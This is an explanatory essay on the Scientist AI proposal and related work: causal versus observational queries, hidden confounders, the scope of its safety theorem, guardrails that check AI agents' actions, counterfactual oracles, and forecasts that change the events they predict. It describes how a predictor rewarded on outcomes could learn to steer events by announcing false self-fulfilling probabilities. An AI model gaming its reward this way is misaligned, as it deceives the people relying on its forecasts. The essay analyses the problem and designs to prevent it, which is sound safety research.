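In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates causal hypotheses that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. Their main concern is safety, so they want a system that understands the world but has no goals in it. Such a system could help scientists and check the actions of other AI systems.

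LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, makes the boldest claim about causes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that the system learns to propose causal mechanisms, "as opposed to merely learning correlations". They would like to ask it whether a drug will treat a lung disease and whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. Both questions are about the effect of an action. However, they describe a full causal world model as an ultimate aim.

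Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the most detailed account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They argue that a neural network can approximate the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data, including probabilities about the consequences of actions. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its data and prior assumptions, and never on what the answers might cause. They note that an honest answer can still be wrong, for example because of insufficient data or a bad prior.

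### From statements to probabilities

The design in the 2026 paper works like this:

1. Software turns each source into statements that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is such a statement. "Hello!" is not, but a statement that a particular person said "Hello!" is.
2. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that someone said it.
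3. The designers define a very large class of structural causal models. Each model W is a program that gives the causes of any statement, some random noise, and the equation that makes the statement true or false.
4. Every model gets some prior probability, and models with shorter descriptions get more.
5. Updating the prior on the fixed dataset D gives the posterior. A model's posterior probability is proportional to P(W) × P(D | W), its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data.
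6. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly, so the designers train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the results.

Step 2 addresses a weakness of language models. If a newspaper reports that texting makes teenagers shallow, the dataset records only that the newspaper made the claim. The claim itself is a separate statement, and its probability depends on how well it explains all the evidence. It would not automatically become more probable if a thousand other newspapers repeated it.

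A second network, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain the data, such as "this patient was severely ill". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. The system could therefore include a confounder that nobody recorded, which a model limited to the columns of a hospital database cannot do.

There is little evidence yet on how well this would work in practice. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks approximated the posterior over causal models. They caution that those studies covered only narrow subjects and theories with short descriptions, and that nobody had shown how to scale up the methods. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales, but their overview gives no results.

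### Two questions about the same treatment

A user asks the Predictor for the probability of a statement y given a context x. In the 2026 paper, the ideal answer is

P(y | x, D)

Suppose the system's causal model correctly describes how severity, treatment and death are related among the thousand patients. If a doctor asks for the probability that a patient will die, given that the patient received the treatment, the right answer is still 25%, and for an untreated patient it is 18%. The causal model doesn't change these answers, because the doctor has asked for an observational prediction of how often patients in each group die.

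To find out what the treatment does, the doctor needs a do-query. If the candidate causal models are alternatives to one another, the answer is

P(y | do(x), D) = Σ_W P(W | D) P(y | do(x), W)

For each model W, the system replaces the equation that decides who gets the treatment, calculates the resulting probability of death, and weights it by the model's posterior probability. If the system is certain of the true model, the probability of death is 17.5% with treatment and 30% without.

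The two kinds of query also have different implications for the past. Of the 500 treated patients, 400 were severely ill, so learning that a patient received the treatment raises the probability of severe illness from 50% to 80%. Deciding to treat a patient cannot change how ill the patient already was, so the probability stays at 50% under do(treatment). Bengio and colleagues likewise require that a do-query about the system's own answer leave its beliefs about the past unchanged, though it may change its predictions about the future. An operator can test whether the system meets this requirement, much as a shop owner can check whether a simulated customer's past purchases depend on today's price.

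A carefully worded ordinary query can sometimes replace a do-query. The doctor could ask for the probability of death given that the hospital tossed a coin to decide who got the treatment and this patient got it. Whether the patient was treated then has nothing to do with severity. If the Predictor has learned what a coin toss implies, its answer should match the answer to the do-query. The short question is risky because it omits how the patient was chosen, so the Predictor's answer will reflect how doctors usually choose patients.

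### Which actions the requirements cover

The 2026 paper contains one requirement about do-queries. Under Requirement 3.28, training must enable the Predictor to answer them correctly when the action is the release of one of the system's own answers. For example, the Predictor must be able to estimate the chance of a bank run if the system announces that a bank has a 30% chance of failing. No numbered requirement covers do-queries about other actions an operator might take, such as giving a drug or raising a price.

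Other passages allow for such questions. Bengio and colleagues want to use the Predictor as a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause a specified harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They also say their rules don't prevent training on do-queries about harmful outcomes. One way they suggest to teach the notation is to generate examples from small pieces of sampled causal models. An example might pair a graph in which the day of the week affects both price and sales with the correct result of changing the price. Such examples could teach the network to work out an effect from a given causal model, but not which model is true of a particular shop.

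The guardrail's formal definition is narrower than its stated aim. It compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer. For a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions, the paper says only that the operator needs a cautious default for when the proposed action looks riskier.

The gap matters because a guardrail could make the same mistake as a doctor. Suppose an AI agent that manages the hospital proposes to stop the treatment. A guardrail that uses ordinary queries would calculate an 18% risk of death for untreated patients and 25% for treated ones, and let the agent go ahead. A guardrail that used do-queries and had the true model would calculate that stopping the treatment raises mortality from 17.5% to 30%, and block the proposal.

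The paper also leaves the mathematics of do-queries unfinished. Expressions containing do() are not part of the formal language it defines (Remark 3.30). Including them would mean rebuilding the definitions with causal equations as the basic objects, which Bengio and colleagues leave for later. This is probably a gap in the paper rather than a fundamental obstacle, since mathematicians already know how to define interventions in ordinary structural causal models. But for now, an operator who wants to know the effect of a drug has to rely on a capability that the paper neither requires nor fully defines.

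### A thousand patients without severity

Suppose the system can answer do-queries perfectly, but the hospital never recorded severity. The records show only that 125 of 500 treated patients and 90 of 500 untreated patients died. At least two causal models could have produced these records.

In the harmful-treatment model, doctors chose whom to treat for reasons unrelated to patients' chances of survival, and the treatment raises the death rate by 7 points, from 18% to 25%. In the hidden-severity model, doctors mostly treated the sickest patients, and the treatment lowers the death rate by 12.5 points, from 30% to 17.5%.

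Both models predict that half the patients get the treatment, that 25% of those patients die and that 18% of the others do. They therefore give the same probability to any set of records of this kind. When the system updates on the data, it multiplies the prior probability of each model by the same number. If the models started equally probable, they will stay equally probable however many patients' records the system sees.

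With equal probabilities, the predicted death rate is (25 + 17.5)/2 = 21.25% if the hospital treats everyone and (18 + 30)/2 = 24% if it treats no one. On average, then, the treatment reduces mortality by 2.75 points. The same system could give all the following answers, and each would be correct given its data and prior:

| What the operator asks | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of death, given that the patient received the treatment | 25% |
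| Probability of death, given that the patient did not receive it | 18% |
| Probability of death if the hospital treats everyone | 21.25% |
| Probability of death if the hospital treats no one | 24% |
| Probability that the treatment raises mortality | 50% |

The last answer is the most useful because it shows the hospital that the records have not settled the question. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to hide this uncertainty. When two explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training doesn't penalize a network for putting all its confidence in one of them. The network might estimate that the treatment raises mortality by 7 points or that it lowers mortality by 12.5, depending on chance during training. A system that keeps both explanations can show the hospital that it needs to start recording severity or run a trial.

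But the treatment doesn't reduce mortality by 2.75 points in either model. If the hospital reads only the third and fourth rows, it may conclude that the treatment is mildly helpful. In fact, treating a thousand patients instead of none would either cause 70 deaths or prevent 125.

A confidence interval around the answer might not reveal this either. The intervals in the 2026 paper describe how far the network's answer may be from the exact posterior probability, and that distance shrinks with more computing power. With enough computing power, the system could report 21.25% with almost no margin of error while the two models still disagreed by 7.5 points about what would happen if everyone got the treatment. To see that disagreement, the operator has to ask about the models themselves or read the explanations behind the answer.

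### How the prior decides

The average favours the treatment because of the probabilities the two models started with, which were equal. Treating everyone reduces expected mortality if the hidden-severity model has a probability above 7/19.5, or about 36%. Below that, the same calculation on the same records favours stopping the treatment.

In the 2025 proposal, the prior probability of a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. The hidden-severity model is likely to be longer, because it has to specify an additional variable and more death rates. If each extra bit halves the probability and the model is just one bit longer, its probability would be one third, and the expected effect would change from a 2.75-point reduction in mortality to a 0.5-point increase. If it were ten bits longer, the system would assign a probability of more than 99.9% to the treatment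 being harmful.

The number of bits also depends on the language the designers use to write the theories. The hidden-severity model would take fewer bits in a language with a short expression for "doctors treat the sickest patients first". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question.

A real system would have more data than these thousand records. If that data covered hundreds of other diseases, and doctors usually gave strong treatments to the sickest patients, the hidden-severity model would become more probable here, even if it was longer. Good epidemiologists reason this way too, and doing so across all of medicine could be one of the design's main benefits. The conclusion would still rest on an analogy with other diseases, and this treatment might be an exception.

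The possibilities also extend far beyond two models. The records do not show how the 500 treated patients would have fared without the treatment, or how the other 500 would have fared with it. Depending on those unknown outcomes, the death rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5% if the hospital treated everyone, and from 9% to 59% if it treated no one. The treatment could therefore lower the death rate by as much as 46.5 percentage points or raise it by as much as 53.5. Only assumptions or other kinds of evidence can narrow that range.

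### What the paper assumes about the data

The example of the thousand patients illustrates a general limit. The causal hierarchy theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that even perfect knowledge of every observational probability is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions (discussed in Richens and Everitt, 2024, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*). To work out an intervention's effect without experimental data, a system needs assumptions that don't come from the records, such as that severity was the only confounder.

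Bengio and colleagues include one such assumption in Scientist AI by restricting its causal models to those in which causes come before their effects. This rules out some cases of reverse causation, since a death on Friday cannot have caused a treatment on Monday. It doesn't rule out confounding by hidden severity, because severe illness comes before both the treatment and the death.

Three further requirements in the 2026 paper might seem to solve the problem.

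The class of models must include a correct one. Bengio and colleagues think this is reasonable because the models can be computer programs of any length. In the hospital example, the class includes both the harmful-treatment and the hidden-severity model, so the correct model is probably among the candidates, but meeting this requirement does not help the system find it.

The paper requires the data to be informative, which it defines using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. As the dataset grows, it must come to reveal as much about the causal model as all the observable facts could. If no one measures severity and nothing else reveals it, severity is not one of those facts, so the dataset can fully meet the requirement without distinguishing between the two models.

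Finally, the causal mechanisms behind future events must be the same as those behind past events. This is plausible for the laws of physics, but even if a mechanism stays the same, the records may not show how it behaves under a new action. Suppose a rule determines whether a pneumonia patient with asthma survives, based partly on where the patient is treated. If every such patient in the records was treated in hospital, the data show only the rule's results for hospital treatment. Two candidate rules could both fit those records and still give completely different predictions for patients treated at home.

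The paper's definition of accuracy reflects these limits. It requires a Predictor to approach the posterior, interpret the statements in the question correctly, and avoid confident predictions where the posterior is uncertain. A system that reported 21.25% and 24% for the hospital would meet that definition, whichever model was true.

### Whether good decisions require a causal model

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. This result might seem to offer a way round the hierarchy theorem. They measure decision quality by regret, the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best possible one. If the agent has no regret, an observer can recover the whole causal model of everything that affects the payoff. If it has a little regret, the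 recovered model has errors roughly proportional to that regret.

Their proof extracts the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes, as the umbrella problem can illustrate. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The agent can't see the sky, but it learns that someone has set the barometer to "low" and may also have used a machine that guarantees a dry day. It carries the umbrella unless the chance that the machine was used exceeds 60%.

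At that point, the chance of rain must be 10%. The machine is off 40% of the time, so the agent must believe that it rains on 25% of days when someone sets the barometer to "low". If the agent switches its choice at the same point when someone sets the barometer to "high", it doesn't treat the barometer as a cause of rain. An agent that had learned only the correlation would treat the forced "low" reading as a sign of bad weather and carry the umbrella too often. An observer who tries many such combinations can work out which things the agent treats as causes and how strong their effects are.

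This is a good reason to want Scientist AI to have a causal model, since a system without one will give bad advice when conditions change. But the proof assumes an agent that already makes good decisions under all these changes, and does not show that training on a large dataset will produce one. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. In the case of the hospital without severity records, their result means that no system, however capable, can be reliable without further evidence.

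The theorems also require the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and they cover only decisions that do not affect that environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. This excludes treating a patient. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorems can be extended to decisions that do affect the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. In their medical example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had an unfamiliar treatment, and the doctor has to judge their risks without experimenting on them. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

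### Learning from other people's experiments

Children learn that a switch controls a light by flicking it, and scientists learn about causes by running trials. Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI will perform no experiments, which raises the question of whether it could learn about causes if observation is not enough. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a competitive AI system would have to run experiments and gather information for itself. They reply that other software or people can do this, and that the Predictor can learn from the results.

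The reply is correct within its limits, because a trial is equally informative whoever runs it. Suppose another hospital uses coin tosses to decide which 100 of 200 patients get the treatment, and 18 treated and 30 untreated patients die. A million ordinary records could not settle whether the hidden-severity model or the harmful-treatment model was right, but these results are about 280 times as probable under the hidden-severity model. If the two models were equally probable before the trial, the hidden-severity model is now more than 99% probable.

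The dataset might contain the other hospital's measurements, or only a journal article about them. The system would treat an article as a claim by its authors and would have to judge how far to trust it. It would also have to judge whether the two hospitals' patients respond to the treatment in the same way. This is more careful than how a language model absorbs the same article, but it requires a great deal of judgment, and nobody has yet shown that the system's network is capable of it.

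The reply is weaker when nobody has tried the action. No published trial shows what would happen if a particular shop charged $5 on a Tuesday, and researchers rejected as unethical a trial that would have sent severely ill pneumonia patients home. The system might still make a reasonable forecast from similar cases. Bengio and colleagues also suggest in their 2025 proposal that the system could help design experiments, so it could tell the shop owner which test would be most informative, though the owner would then have to run it.

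The results would reach the Predictor slowly. The 2026 design keeps the dataset fixed during training and does not let the consequences of the system's answers influence that run. If the shop changed its price on the system's advice, the sales figures could go into a larger dataset for a later version. Bengio and colleagues accept this delay because they think a system rewarded for the results of its answers could learn to steer events. A system that experimented freely might learn about causes faster, but it would lose the feature their safety argument depends on.

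### What the safety guarantee covers

The central theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the danger that training might accidentally produce a Predictor whose answers lead to serious harm. At any point in training, it says,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share in any group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, to use invented numbers, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice.

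They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

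The argument applies to errors that make the Predictor differ from the posterior, but a mistake about a confounder can be in the posterior itself. Suppose the prior favours the harmful-treatment model, the hidden-severity model is true, and a thousand hospitals have the same kind of records. A perfectly trained Predictor would advise all of them to stop the treatment, and for every thousand patients who then went untreated, 125 more would die than if all had been treated. These errors would be consistent with one another without any deception or bad luck in training, because they would all come from the same gap in the data.

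This Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem measures the harm from its answers using the posterior, and according to the posterior, stopping the treatment saves lives. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor. They treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers as a separate question.

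The guarantee does not protect against an operator who asks for P(y | x) and takes the answer as the effect of x. This error is neither deliberate misuse nor a fault in the Predictor. The guardrail might catch it, but only if it runs the right do-query and has a safe default. Under the paper's assumptions, withholding an answer is the cautious choice; cases where it is risky need separate analysis. The hospital is one of those cases, because patients may die whether it continues the treatment or stops it.

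## How Scientist AI handles answers that change events

Releasing a forecast is an action that can change the event being forecast. For example, a credit score can affect whether a borrower repays. Scientist AI would face this problem with any question whose answer people act on. To foresee the result, it needs an interventional prediction that treats releasing the answer as the action.

### A model that takes its own output as evidence

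Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns to play from the records of an expert who always knew where the prize was. In those records, every opened box contained the prize. The model then has to choose a box without knowing what the expert knew. If it picks box 1 and treats its choice like one of the expert's, it calculates

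P(prize | box 1) = 1

and it would be just as certain about box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it gets the right answer:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both which box the expert opened and what was inside. It did not influence the model's choice, so that choice is not evidence about the location.

The same error can outweigh real evidence. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to

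(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

even though the machine has just failed to pay. If it treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. The model that counted its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the other model came to favour the best machine in all three.

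A forecaster can make this mistake with its own announcements. Suppose half of all banks are weak and 40% of those fail, while 2% of sound banks fail. In the past, a forecaster labelled 90% of sound banks and 10% of weak banks "low risk", and depositors ignored the labels. Among banks with that label, 5.8% failed. A regulator asks how likely an unexamined bank is to fail if the forecaster announces that it is low risk. A system that treats the announcement as evidence about the bank will answer 5.8%. The correct answer is 21%, the average for all banks, because the announcement does not change whether the bank is weak. A regulator who believed the 5.8% figure might try to prevent failures by issuing reassuring forecasts.

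Bengio and colleagues apply this reasoning to Scientist AI by treating every released answer as an intervention. This keeps the system from drawing false conclusions about a bank's condition, but it still has to learn how depositors would react to an answer.

### Training without a reward for steering

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money arrives. His formula for their reaction gives these results:

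| Announced chance of success | Actual chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| No announcement | 40% |
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

Suppose developers train a predictor by releasing its answers, waiting for the outcomes and rewarding a low squared error. Answering 10% or 90% gives an expected error of 0.09, and answering 80% gives 0.16. The predictor gets the lowest expected error, 0.05, by announcing either 0% or 100%. Both answers are false, but like the false credit score of 0% in the lending example, they have low expected error because they make the outcome easier to predict.

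*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that changing the scoring rule does not solve this problem. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability, provided the forecast cannot affect the event. If the forecast can affect the event, every such rule has cases where the only self-consistent answer, meaning one that is still correct after people react to it, does not get the best score. Under some assumptions about the rule and the likely reactions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent.

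Bengio and colleagues use consequence-invariant training to remove this incentive. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of an answer, but they must never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. They grade it only on how closely it matches the posterior from a fixed dataset. Telling the founder 0% would not change that dataset, so it could not improve the grade.

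Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the idea, illustrated with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If a predictor forecasts an upward step with any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore keep the number near +5 by forecasting 75% whenever it was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat outcomes alike if the prior does not distinguish between them, and here the prior does not distinguish up from down. If the predictor forecasts 75% at −3, it must forecast 25% at +3, so it cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards zero, because doing so treats up and down alike, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They require the symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor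 it produces, and say that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

The training rule also conflicts with a common way of choosing software. Suppose developers release two versions for a year and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. They may be selecting the version that is better at making its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid choosing between versions based on the errors they make after release.

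The system's answers can still influence events. If it tells the founder 10%, her investors may leave even though the system has no stake in the result. The training is meant to ensure only that the system did not learn to give such answers because of their effects.

### Answers that remain true after release

In the 2026 paper, a released answer q is consistent if

q = P(y | x, do(answer = q))

where the right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of what will happen once people have read q. In the start-up example, 10%, 80% and 90% all satisfy this condition. The 80% is precarious, because announcing slightly more or less leads to a result further from 80% than the announcement was.

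The Predictor gives one probability for each possible announcement, as in the table, so it does not have to choose among them. The Scaffold, the surrounding software, decides which answer to release. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it could choose the answer with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm, or use calibration on the fixed dataset.

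An audit can reveal how the Scaffold chose, but the choice still favours some outcomes over others. Suppose the start-up would have a 90% chance of success if the Scaffold announced 90%, and a 10% chance if it announced 10%. Investors would put in $10 million after the first announcement and $200,000 after the second, and would lose it all if the company failed. Their expected losses would be $1 million and $180,000. A Scaffold that minimised the chance of failure would therefore announce 90%, while one that minimised investors' expected losses would announce 10%.

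Some questions have no consistent answer. The bank that offered counselling to borrowers with scores above 15% had this problem because counselling cut their default rate from 20% to 10%. The 2026 paper lets the Scaffold release an answer that nearly meets the condition. A score of 15% would be 5 points too low, and one of 15.01% would be 5.01 points too high. A Scaffold that selected answers only by the size of their error would release 15%, and twice as many borrowers would default as with 15.01%.

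Operators can easily misread a consistent answer as a judgement of the start-up's merits. If the Scaffold announces 90%, an investor may conclude that the business is excellent, although its chance without an announcement was 40%. The investor could not detect this mistake from the Scaffold's record of accuracy, because announcements of 10% for the same companies would have looked just as accurate.

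The founder can make a more costly mistake, because the forecast already includes a prediction of what she will do. Suppose that if the system announces 10%, there is an 80% chance that she gives up, in which case the company fails. If she carries on, it has a 50% chance. Overall, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the announcement is consistent. She may take it to mean that carrying on has a 10% chance of working, and give up. To decide, she needs

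P(success | do(carry on), do(answer = 10%))

which is 50%. The doctor who sent home the woman with asthma made a similar mistake, by using a prediction that assumed she would get hospital care to decide whether she needed it.

### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a different way to remove the incentive to steer events. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

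1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. With some small probability, a random mechanism hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because what happens when people read the answer does not affect the reward. In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested making predictions as if the AI did not exist or did not affect the rest of the world.

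Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would earn 6 without a public forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public forecasts did not, because it still predicted what profits would be without a public forecast. For this company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

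Heitzig objects that anyone who reads such an answer is not in the world it describes. The founder would hear 40%, but if her investors heard it too, her chance would fall to 31%. This is a good objection if she wants to know what will happen, but a weaker one if she is deciding whether to request a public forecast at all, since she then needs to compare 40% with the likely result of publishing one.

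Warnings are another case where it is useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose a dam has a 60% chance of collapsing if nobody intervenes and a 1% chance if engineers repair it. The city needs to hear the 60% figure, even though it will prompt the repair that makes it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also says that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true. But an auditor who compared the 60% with what happened after the repair might wrongly conclude that the oracle's estimates are too high.

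The answer's meaning also depends on what people do when they don't see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. If doctors would give a pneumonia patient intensive care when the answer was hidden, the oracle may correctly report a low risk of death, but that is her risk with intensive care, not her risk if she is sent home.

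The hospital also can't get around a hidden answer by asking a second oracle. The first oracle could predict that the hospital will do this, and would then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig also objects to choosing among consistent answers. Whoever picks 10%, 80% or 90% makes a decision about the founder's future on grounds that her question did not provide, and a capable system could learn to use that freedom to get outcomes it prefers. In Scientist AI, the Scaffold makes the choice, which reduces the danger of a hidden preference in the Predictor, but someone still has to write the rule for choosing. Heitzig proposes a rule that reports a set of probabilities instead of picking one.

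It would not be enough to require that the result of announcing a set falls within it. The sets {10%} and {90%} both pass that test, so the system would still have to choose, and the useless answer "between 0% and 100%" always passes. Heitzig therefore requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C is the reported set, C′ is any subset of it, and f(C′) is the probability of success if people act as though C′ had been the whole answer. C contains exactly these probabilities, so whichever part of the answer the founder takes seriously, the resulting probability will still be in C. C′ can be empty, which means giving no answer, so C always includes the 40%. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, and the system would report that one.

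If the system may report only intervals, the calculation can be simple. It starts with 40%, the chance when there is no announcement. Announcing 40% would lead to a chance of 31%, and announcing 31% would lead to about 23%. Repeating this correction moves the forecast down towards 10%, the self-fulfilling value, at which the announced chance equals the resulting one. The system therefore reports an interval of 10% to 40%.

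This result assumes that small changes in the announcement don't cause jumps in the outcome, and that announcing a higher probability never makes the event less likely. The second assumption, called monotonicity, fails for the dam because a more alarming forecast leads people to repair it. A smallest set still exists in such cases, but it may not be an interval with these endpoints.

Announcing a range must also never lead to a result outside the results its individual values would produce. Heitzig's full start-up example breaks this condition because ambiguity unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 40%. The smallest set then contains the values from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. He also considers a rule that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives a range of 10% to 90%. Announcing that range would make her chance of success about 41%.

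People still have to choose between these rules, as Heitzig acknowledges. The smaller interval can also depend heavily on the estimated chance without an answer, so an error of two points in that estimate could turn a warning into an endorsement. If people reacted as in the table but that chance were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%. If it were 81%, the interval would be 81% to 90%, because the sequence would move up towards 90% instead of down towards 10%.

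The 10% to 40% range would be just as wide if the system had a perfect model of everyone's reactions, so an operator who mistakes it for a confidence interval may wrongly expect more data to narrow it. The range also would not show whether the system had mispredicted those reactions or missed a confounder. The upper figure, 40%, is the founder's chance if the system announces nothing, but she may take it as the best she can hope for after the announcement. Under the assumptions of the interval result, her chance after the announcement would be at most 31%, which is what it would be if the system announced 40% alone.

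Suppose she would leave her job for the start-up only if it had at least a 25% chance of success. The interval includes values on both sides of 25%, so the system has left her to choose whether to plan for the worst case, the best case or something in between. She could instead ask for her chance of success if she leaves her job and her chance if she stays, given what the investors will hear.

A set of probabilities may be more useful to a guardrail, which can act cautiously when the answer is unclear. Heitzig suggests that the guardrail use the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or defer the decision. Suppose the limit is a 5% risk of harm. Given a single estimate of 3%, the guardrail would release the answer, but given a range of 2% to 8%, it would withhold the answer or send it to a person for review. If the ranges were wide, the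 guardrail would often block harmless answers too.

All the methods that account for readers' reactions need good estimates of how people would respond to answers they never received. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. Heitzig also lists it as unresolved, because only the answer the system actually gives has an observed outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding results from small, deliberately created situations in which predictions affect outcomes. An operator assessing many start-ups could also withhold the forecast from a random half of them. This would measure the effect of the forecasts it released, but not of the other consistent answers it could have released.
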